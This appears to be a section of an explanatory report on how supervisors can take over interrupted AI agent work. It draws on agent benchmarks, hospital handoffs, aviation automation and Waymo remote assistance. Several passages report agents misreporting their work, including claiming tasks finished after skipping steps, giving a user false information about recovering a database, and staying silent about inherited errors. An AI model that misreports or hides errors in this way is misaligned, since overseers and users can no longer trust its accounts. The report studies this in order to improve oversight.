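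The typical error became evident 17 steps after it occurred, while agents could see only the last 20 screenshots. When agents started 25 steps after the error instead of 20, the screenshot of the mistake was no longer visible. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then noticed problems more often (21.0% instead of 16.2%) but completed fewer tasks (18.9% instead of 25.5%). Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences became easier to see but the cause became harder to find. The two distances involved partly different tasks, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, a handoff note that covers only the end of the trace will often omit the step that the successor most needs to see.

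### Does it help to be told?

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) varied how much the successor learned about an inherited error. They restored 129 situations from simulated customer service, phone apps and other tool-based tasks, each just after an agent's mistake. Twelve models then continued the tasks with different amounts of help. A complete recovery meant correcting the error, finishing the task and damaging nothing else. In customer service, it also meant telling the user about the error.

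| What the successor learned | Corrected the error | Recovered completely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% |
| That an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% |
| Which action was wrong | 2% | 2% |
| What it had changed, how to undo it and when to involve the user | 11% | 5% |

Telling most of these models that there was an error, or even where it was, made almost no difference. They improved only when they also received a repair plan. The best, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21% of errors without help, 27% when told the location and 43% with a plan. Some errors were impossible to fix, and for many others the researchers knew of no fix. In the customer-service and scripted tool cases where they had demonstrated a fix, the best model with a plan recovered completely 54% of the time.

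The plans were better than any real handoff note is likely to be, because the researchers knew the correct outcome and had tested ways to reach it. Ten of the twelve models were open-weight, and several of those were small or old. A person who learned which refund was wrong might well work out the rest. Still, the result is a reason to write more than "12 refunds are wrong." The note should give each customer's name, the amount sent, the amount due and a way to correct the difference.

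Dokme and colleagues also show why a successor shouldn't treat a finished task as proof that the earlier work was sound. In the phone-app tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the final check left the original error in place. Some of those left a duplicate payment uncorrected.

### What a better display does for people

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each. The participants worked at a large technology company and used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its user a trace with screenshots.

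In the first study, people missed small errors that mattered. One person ordered food through the agent and believed its log, which showed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser contained two. In another task, the agent compared the cost of annual aquarium passes with day tickets. In six attempts it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed.

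In the second study, people judged finished work from different kinds of summary. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable, as the refund agent's process would.

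The researchers then built a display that marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant screenshots and lines of the trace. In the third study, each person judged four results with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half the results were wrong. When people correctly rejected a wrong result, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. The confidence interval for this difference includes zero, so it could be due to chance.

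Accuracy barely changed, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one. The published averages imply that people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong results with either display, so the small gain came from accepting two more correct ones. The new display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. People who accepted a wrong result rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

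This may be because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues marked the requirements by hand according to the agent's trace. If the trace wrongly reported a requirement as met, the display showed a green check mark. The display let people read the agent's account faster without making it more accurate, and the researchers suspect that the check marks added to the false confidence. A display that based its marks on independent records might do better, but they didn't test one.

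The participants liked seeing the assumptions and what the agent had failed to find. That information is useful in a handoff because a list of completed actions leaves it out. For example, if an agent couldn't find a price and estimated it, the log would show only that the agent filled in a price.

### What standard notes achieve in hospitals

Hospitals have tested how to hand over unfinished work well. The best-known method is I-PASS, which gives doctors a fixed order for passing on information about a patient at the end of a shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

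In a 2014 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Amy Starmer and colleagues reported on its introduction in nine hospitals. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study compared the same hospitals before and after the program, without a control group, so other changes could have contributed to the improvement. But unpreventable harm hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 cases per 100), as one would expect if the improvement came from better handoffs rather than healthier patients. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The program also included workshops, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep people using it, so the effect of the format alone is unknown. A later randomized trial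 in eight intensive care units found that staff were less likely to feel unprepared because of a poor handoff, but patients' stays did not get measurably shorter.

The refund supervisor has fewer advantages than an incoming doctor. The incoming doctor has trained for the same job as the outgoing one, who can answer questions from memory. The incoming doctor can also examine the patient instead of relying on the note. The supervisor may never have issued a refund, and the agent's answers may be wrong. But the supervisor can check the payment service's own records, much as the doctor can examine the patient.

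The receiver's part is the easiest to overlook when an agent writes the handover note. The agent can produce clear text that the supervisor reads and forgets. If the supervisor had to write down what they planned to do before acting, software could compare that plan with the state of the job. A supervisor who wrote "send the remaining 140" would learn that two of those requests are already with the payment service.

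### Why the agent's own account is not enough

Even an honest agent can't report an error it hasn't detected. The refund agent would describe all 260 refunds as complete because it hasn't detected the error, and asking it for a more detailed summary would only repeat the mistake at greater length.

Agents also report work they haven't done. In one run that Hu and colleagues collected, the user asked for his usual restaurant order. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3, carried on without it and reported at step 43 that it had finished. Replit's agent also gave its user false information about whether he could recover his database.

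Even an agent that knows about an error may not mention it. Dokme and colleagues counted how often agents in simulated customer service told the user about a mistake they had inherited. Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user in 74% of runs. None of the other eleven models did in more than 6%, even when the researchers told them there was an error or where it was. With a plan, one small model told the user in 61% of runs but corrected nothing.

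The key facts in a handoff should therefore come from records that the agent didn't write. In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, software filled in the changed files, the last test command and its result from the logs. The model still wrote the rest, including its interpretation of the problem, the work completed, the failures encountered, uncertainties and a recommended next step.

If the refund agent writes its own log, an entry that reads "refunded" is only another statement by the agent. The software that runs the agent can keep a separate record, which the agent can't alter, of each request the agent sent and each reply it received. That record is better evidence, but it will still contain a wrong charge if a faulty tool supplied one. The payment service's ledger is better still, since it lists the money that actually moved.

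### Keeping the state of a task outside the agent

A note written only when the agent stops may come too late, because the useful facts are scattered through the trace. Some 2026 designs instead keep a separate record of the task while the agent works.

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested such a record in simulated office projects. The user asked for steps out of order, canceled some and mentioned finished ones again. A program recorded each step as to do, blocked, done or canceled. It marked a step as done only when it had a receipt, meaning evidence that the action had taken place, and did not count the agent's own statement that it had finished.

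The researchers then varied how the record influenced the agent, a large open model called Qwen3-235B. With only the conversation, the agent completed 38% of projects without a mistake. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%. When the program also gave it the checklist's implications at each turn, such as that a step was already done, the rate rose to 84%. When the program blocked actions that conflicted with the record, the rate reached 98%.

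The modest effect of the checklist is the most relevant result for a handoff, because it shows that a reader may not act on an accurate record. In one project, the agent remarked that a step was already marked as done and then carried it out again. Oddly, an unverified record that the agent kept itself worked better than the accurate checklist. Perhaps writing the entries made the agent use them, as with the doctor who repeats the main points back.

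The differences shrank when the model reasoned before each turn, and blocking actions then had no clear advantage over instructions. Blocking can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues found in a different test that when the program had to judge from free text whether an action was due, enforcing its judgment made a smaller model do worse than it did with no record. A block on second refunds should be fairly safe, because whether a customer has already received a refund is a question of fact. It would also protect customers from a supervisor who had misread the note.

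*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general record for agents that use a computer. It lists the task's requirements, values that later steps will need (such as file locations), and the evidence collected so far. Each requirement is pending, verified or invalidated, and only a separate checking component can change its status. In one task, the agent appeared to have exported an image from a document. The checker didn't find the file on the disk and kept the requirement pending, so the agent had to try again.

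With this design, one small model's success rate on a standard set of desktop tasks rose from 27.0% to 46.9%, and a larger one's from 31.6% to 62.2%. A model that already solved 75.2% gained much less, reaching 78.9%. When Wu and colleagues examined 83 failed runs, they blamed the checker for 30%, typically because it had accepted weak evidence or missed a later change that undid earlier progress. They intend the record to be readable enough for a person to take over from it, but they measured only how well agents did.

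Receipts alone would not expose the refund agent's error, because all 12 wrong refunds have receipts, which prove that a payment happened but not that the amount was right. The requirement has to be that the refund equals the second charge. The record would then show 248 customers as verified, 12 as invalidated and 140 as pending.

### A handoff note for the refund job

Suppose the shop's list of charges stopped loading partway through the job, and the agent used a week-old copy for 30 customers. The prices of 12 of their orders had changed since the copy was made. The agent then lost its connection to the payment service and stopped. An ordinary summary would be short and, as far as the agent knew, accurate: 260 refunds completed, 2 awaiting confirmation and 138 remaining.

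A fuller note could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and limits | Refund the second charge to each of 400 customers, exactly once | Supervisor's instructions |
| Done | 260 refunds sent; 248 match the second charge and 12 do not (list attached) | Payment ledger |
| In progress | 2 requests sent at 2:14 p.m. with no reply; neither in the ledger at 2:40, but both may still go through | Request record and payment ledger |
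| Not started | 138 customers with no request and no refund | Request record and payment ledger |
| Rules used | Look up both charges, refund the second, wait for confirmation, then log it | Agent's plan, compared with the request record |
| Failed attempts | The current list of charges failed to load three times, starting at refund 181 | Request record |
| Workarounds | Refunds 181 to 210 used a copy of the list from a week earlier | Record of files opened |
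| Doubts | The copy may not include later changes to orders | Agent's statement, unchecked |
| Cannot be undone | The 260 payments and the 2 open requests; wrong amounts need a second transaction or the customer's agreement | Payment service's rules |
| Access needed | Permission to read the ledger and issue refunds; the supervisor has only the first | Account settings |
| Next safe step | Look up the 2 open requests, and send nothing until their status is clear | Agent's suggestion, for the supervisor to confirm |

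Nobody has tested a note like this on people taking over from an agent. Most of its fields resemble those in KC and Budathoki's structured notes, with additions for work that can't be undone. The source column shows the supervisor which entries they can rely on and which to check. For example, if the software can't reach the payment ledger, the "done" entry has to cite the agent's log instead, so the supervisor knows that nobody has verified the amounts.

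The fields for failed attempts and workarounds record what the agent had been compensating for, because its corrections end when it stops, as the autopilot's did on flight 006. The next step should only read information, so that it does no harm if the rest of the note is wrong. The note gives times because a late payment may still appear in the ledger.

### How the ledger reveals the wrong amounts

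The obvious check is to compare the agent's log with the payment ledger. It would find nothing, because the agent really did send the amounts it logged. The check has to compare each refund with the charge it was supposed to return. For each customer, let *c* be the amount of the second charge and *r* the total refunded so far, both from the ledger. The difference is

*d* = *r* − *c*

A correct refund gives *d* = 0. A customer who has received nothing has *d* = −*c*, and one who has received the right refund twice has *d* = *c*. Any other value means the amount is wrong or something else happened to the order.

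| Customer | Second charge | Refund in the agent's log | Refund in the ledger | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $42 | $42 | $42 | $0 |
| B | $40 | $45 | $45 | +$5 |
| C | $55 | $50 | $50 | −$5 |
| D | $38 | none | none | −$38 |

Customer B used a voucher after the agent's copy of the list was made, so the old price was too high. Customer C added something to the order, so the old price was too low. If six customers like B were each refunded $5 too much and six like C $5 too little, the total refunded to the 260 customers would still be right, and a supervisor who checked only the total would miss all 12 errors. The comparison has to be customer by customer. Software can do that for all 400 in seconds, while a spot check could easily miss every wrong refund.

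This check works because the ledger's charges don't come from the list that misled the agent. It can still raise false alarms. A customer who returned half an order may have received a separate, legitimate refund, which makes *d* positive even though nobody made a mistake. Someone who understands refunds has to look at such cases.

The supervisor can identify the 12 customers from the ledger but needs the workaround field to understand what happened to them. All 12 are among refunds 181 to 210, the ones that field covers, so the supervisor can tell that the other 230 refunds probably don't share the problem, and that whoever sends the last 138 must first make sure the current list of charges is loading again.

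## How much of the work should the supervisor take back?

The refund supervisor now knows which 12 refunds were wrong and that the agent used an old list of charges. To finish the job, they could send the last 138 refunds by hand, correct a few steps and hand the job back, change the rule that caused the errors and let the agent resume, or give the work to another agent or a specialist.

### Four ways to finish the refund job

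The times in this example are invented. Suppose that looking up a charge and sending the refund by hand takes 4 minutes.

| Response | What the supervisor takes back | Time | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the last 138 refunds by hand | The plan and the steps | 9.2 hours | Having the skill and permission |
| Correct the 12 wrong refunds, then hand back | A few steps | 48 minutes | The cause having gone away |
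| Change the rule, check 20 refunds and let the agent resume | The plan | 80 minutes | Having found the faulty rule |
| Give the work to another agent or a specialist | Nothing | Time to brief and check them | The successor not repeating the error |

Even after someone corrected the 12 wrong refunds, the agent would use the old list again if the current one failed to load. Handing the task back right after the corrections is tempting because someone has to make them anyway, so it adds no work.

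The faulty rule was to use a copy of the list whenever the current one was unavailable. The supervisor could tell the agent to take every charge from the payment ledger instead, and to stop if it can't. The agent would then prepare 20 refunds without sending them, and the supervisor would spend 4 minutes checking each against the customer's order.

This works only if the supervisor has found the faulty rule. If they had looked at only one wrong refund, for a customer with a voucher, they might have told the agent to subtract vouchers, and customers who had added something to their order would still get too little.

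Checking 20 refunds gives some protection against a wrong diagnosis. If 28 of the 138 refunds were still wrong, a random sample of 20 would have less than a 1% chance of including none of them. If only 6 were wrong, the chance would be 38%.

Let *n* be the number of refunds left and *p* the probability that the supervisor has found the right rule. Working by hand takes 4*n* minutes. Trying a new rule takes 80 minutes, plus 4*n* more if the check shows that the rule is wrong, so on average it takes

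80 + (1 − *p*) × 4*n*

This is less than 4*n* when *p* is greater than 20/*n*. With 138 refunds left, a new rule is worth trying if it has more than about a 14% chance of being right. With 25 left, it needs more than an 80% chance, and with 20 or fewer, the supervisor may as well send them by hand. The calculation assumes that the check always exposes a wrong rule and that the agent sends no money until the check is finished.

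### Dropping to simpler automation

Airline pilots have a similar choice when their automation misbehaves. They can program a route into the flight computer, give the autopilot a heading and altitude directly, or switch the autopilot off and fly by hand.

In 1996 American Airlines asked one of its pilots, Warren Vanderburgh, to address accidents and incidents that seemed to come from depending too much on automation. Air Facts Journal's *Stepping down in automation* (2020) describes the class he gave the next year, "Children of the Magenta Line," in which he taught pilots to drop to a simpler level of automation. According to Aviation Week's *Training Video from AA*, he warned especially against reprogramming the flight computer when time is short and workload is high. A Flight Safety Foundation task force found that poor interaction between crews and automatic flight systems had helped cause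 20% of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997.

If an air traffic controller changes the runway shortly before landing, typing in a new approach takes the pilot's attention away from the flight, but setting a new heading only takes a turn of a knob. The pilot takes back the job of deciding where to fly, while the autopilot still makes the small corrections. Switching to a simpler mode helps only if the fault is in the part of the automation that the mode bypasses. The captain of flight 006 switched to a simpler autopilot mode before disconnecting the autopilot, but it still couldn't use the rudder.

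Some airlines turned this advice into a ranking of "levels of automation" and left crews to choose between them. In 2013 a US working group on flight deck automation criticized policies that focused on the automated systems, or on specified levels, instead of on where the aircraft was going. *Recommendation 16-10*, adopted by an advisory committee to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, builds on that criticism. It treats automated systems and manual flying as a set of tools and asks airlines to explain which combinations suit which situations. It also warns that policies about automation alone can shift responsibility for the flight path from the pilots to the machine.

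The working group also found, in its report published by the FAA, that simpler modes can mean more work. Observations of normal flights showed that pilots regularly had to use more basic modes to follow instructions that the flight computer couldn't easily handle. They then had to keep monitoring and recalculating, which the computer would otherwise have done.

For an AI agent, the tools approach means dividing the work by type instead of choosing one level for the whole job. The refund agent could keep looking up charges, software could compare the amounts, and the supervisor could decide the voucher cases. The division could follow the National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), which recommends a high degree of automation for decisions with little uncertainty and risk. For riskier decisions, it says automation should at most suggest an action, unless the design protects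 people's awareness and skills.

### Advising a driverless car

Companies that run driverless cars mostly use remote staff to change or confirm the plan, and leave the driving to the car. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its approach in *Advice, not control* (2026). Nobody watches a car continuously. When a car needs help deciding how to proceed, it sends a specific question to a remote assistant, and its software can use or reject the answer.

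Delay is a good reason not to steer a car remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels 4 meters in that time. The companies that gave averages reported one-way delays of about 80 to 300 milliseconds, and a remote driver would have to wait for the picture to arrive and then for the command to reach the car. Advice is less sensitive to delay because the car keeps reacting to the road on its own.

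Advising cars also takes fewer people than driving them remotely. A remote driver can control only one car at a time, while Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43.

There are exceptions. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some Waymo staff can move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but that they had done so only in training.

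Philip Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that Waymo's assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", even though they don't have full remote control. One incident supports him by showing that a person who controls only the plan can still cause a dangerous action. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an assistant, although all seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It is hard to judge how much the cars depend on such help because all seven refused to disclose how often staff provide it.

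### When every car asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

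In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for them. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The Voice of San Francisco points out that some cars stopped more than once, though some reports treat this count as the number of stalled cars. The count also includes stops caused by traffic, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for a person. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

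The rest needed people on site. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's emergency line. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

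A small rise in requests can cause long waits once staff are at their limit. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. They can keep up with 130 requests a minute, but at 160 the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 55 minutes, the backlog is 1,100 requests, and a car joining the queue would wait almost 8 minutes.

One assistant for 43 cars is enough only if the cars need help at different times, but a power cut affects them all at once. A supervisor with 20 agents has the same problem if they all use the same payment service and it fails.

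Waymo responded mostly by changing the plan for many cars at once. A sudden rise in requests now triggers an alert, and Waymo can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This saves staff from answering the same question hundreds of times, but if someone marks the wrong area, every car there gets the wrong information.

### Correcting a few steps and handing back

Most of the evidence on AI agents is about short takeovers followed by a handback. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tested agents on tasks in professional software. For tasks in the code editor VSCode, an expert watched the agent live, took over when it made a serious error or was about to do something irreversible, and then handed control back. In a separate condition, the agent could ask the expert to perform an action.

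| Agent and type of task | Success alone | Could ask for help | Expert could take over | Takeovers per task | Expert's working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single operations | 55.6% | 55.6% | 100% | 1.0 | 16.0 s |
| GPT-5, longer tasks | 26.7% | 33.3% | 73.3% | 2.9 | 47.5 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, single operations | 38.9% | 38.9% | 100% | 1.4 | 20.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, longer tasks | 6.7% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 3.9 | 62.4 s |

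Takeovers helped a lot, but they may not have saved the expert any time. Across all the software in the benchmark, people averaged 14.8 seconds for a single operation and 83.1 seconds for a longer task. The expert's working time was therefore more than half of what a longer task usually takes by hand, and it doesn't include the time spent watching. The VSCode tasks may have been slower or faster than average, and the percentages suggest there were only about 18 single operations and 15 longer tasks.

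The agents rarely asked for help, at most 0.3 times per task, so a supervisor can't rely on agents like these to ask. The expert in this test stayed involved throughout, which made them much more like the people in Guo and colleagues' study who stepped in selectively and gave control back than like a supervisor who returns after hours away.

A stronger model can also correct the agent. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, used a fast, cheap model called Jev, which picks actions from a list without writing out any reasoning. If Jev picks an action it has already taken twice in the same observed situation, their software blocks it and a large language model chooses the next two actions. Jev then resumes, and the language model takes over again if another loop appears.

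In one text-based household task, Jev had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. It put the tomato in before cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. The language model opened the door and took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task at step 34. On its own, Jev had reached the 100-step limit without finishing.

Yu and colleagues tried seven language models in this role. The table gives the share of tasks solved. Where a language model took part, the figure is the average over all seven models.

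| Tasks | Jev alone | Loop blocked, Jev asked again | Two-action takeovers | Language model throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 77.6% | 82.8% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Navigation | 39.0% | 62.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Cooking | 54.0% | 66.0% | 84.1% | 94.3% |

Short takeovers worked almost as well as full control, and cut the average cost by 71% in the household tasks and 31% in the navigation tasks. In a test with one language model, the success rate on the navigation tasks was 99% when loops triggered the help, but 74% when the same amount of help came at random moments. The evidence for taking over for two actions is weaker, since takeovers of one, two and three actions led to 52, 53 and 50 successes on 60 extra tasks.

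Handing work back also makes sense only if the first agent can continue it. When Yu and colleagues replaced Jev with a much weaker model that solved no navigation tasks alone, takeovers raised its success rate to 88%, but required slightly more calls to the language model than letting the language model do everything (1,763 compared with 1,740).

In the cooking games, help sometimes came too late. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games when it had full control but only 83 when it took over from Jev. In all 17 losses, Jev had done something irreversible, such as ruining an ingredient.

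### When the replacement makes the same mistake

Giving the job to a new agent helps only if the new agent doesn't repeat the first one's error. Asking Jev again is the closest test of this in Yu and colleagues' study. In the navigation tasks, blocking loops and asking Jev again cut excess repetitions from 5,462 to 37, compared with 282 with takeovers. But Jev often still didn't find a way forward, and it solved only 62% of the tasks.

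The language models did better, but they were also stronger, so the comparison can't show how much switching models helps by itself. Nobody in this study replaced Jev with an equally capable model from another company.

A different model may not help if the error comes from the data. If the supervisor gives a new agent the same week-old list, the agent will calculate the same wrong refunds, and so will a person. Agreement between the two agents would then be weak evidence that the amounts are right.

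A payments specialist is less likely to share the agent's misunderstanding of vouchers, and probably already has permission to issue refunds. But they also need to know about the old list, and may not be free until tomorrow.

### Should a person be the fallback at all?

Some experts think a system should reach a safe state without waiting for a person. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car awaiting remote help should keep moving safely or get itself to a safe stop. He thinks a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane arguably belongs at level 3 of driving automation, where a person has to be ready to take over. He adds that a power cut could disable the wireless connection that remote help depends on.

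Aviation accidents give this view some support. The 2013 working group found that investigators had described pilots as out of the control loop in over half of the accidents it reviewed. UN rules require a car to slow down by itself because some drivers don't respond to a takeover request.

But accidents are a biased sample because they leave out the takeovers that worked. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 20% of the normal flights in the working group's data, and those flights ended safely. Malfunctions also occurred in over half of the major incidents it reviewed, in which pilots had prevented an accident, sometimes with no checklist for the failure. The group chose those incidents because the pilots succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often pilots succeed. They are still evidence that people can handle some failures that the designers hadn't foreseen, which no automatic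 response would have covered.

Failing safely also depends on having somewhere safe to stop. A robotaxi that stops in the road may block an ambulance, even if stopping seemed cautious. Parking at the side of the road is better, but someone may still have to collect the car. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that the engineer Missy Cummings saw the outage as a reason to regulate remote help, which assumes that companies will keep using it.

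Bainbridge argued that people are a poor fallback when they have only seconds to act. The supervisor of the refund job has more time, because the agent can safely stop sending money. But 138 customers will still be waiting for their refunds, and some may be overdrawn because the shop charged them twice.
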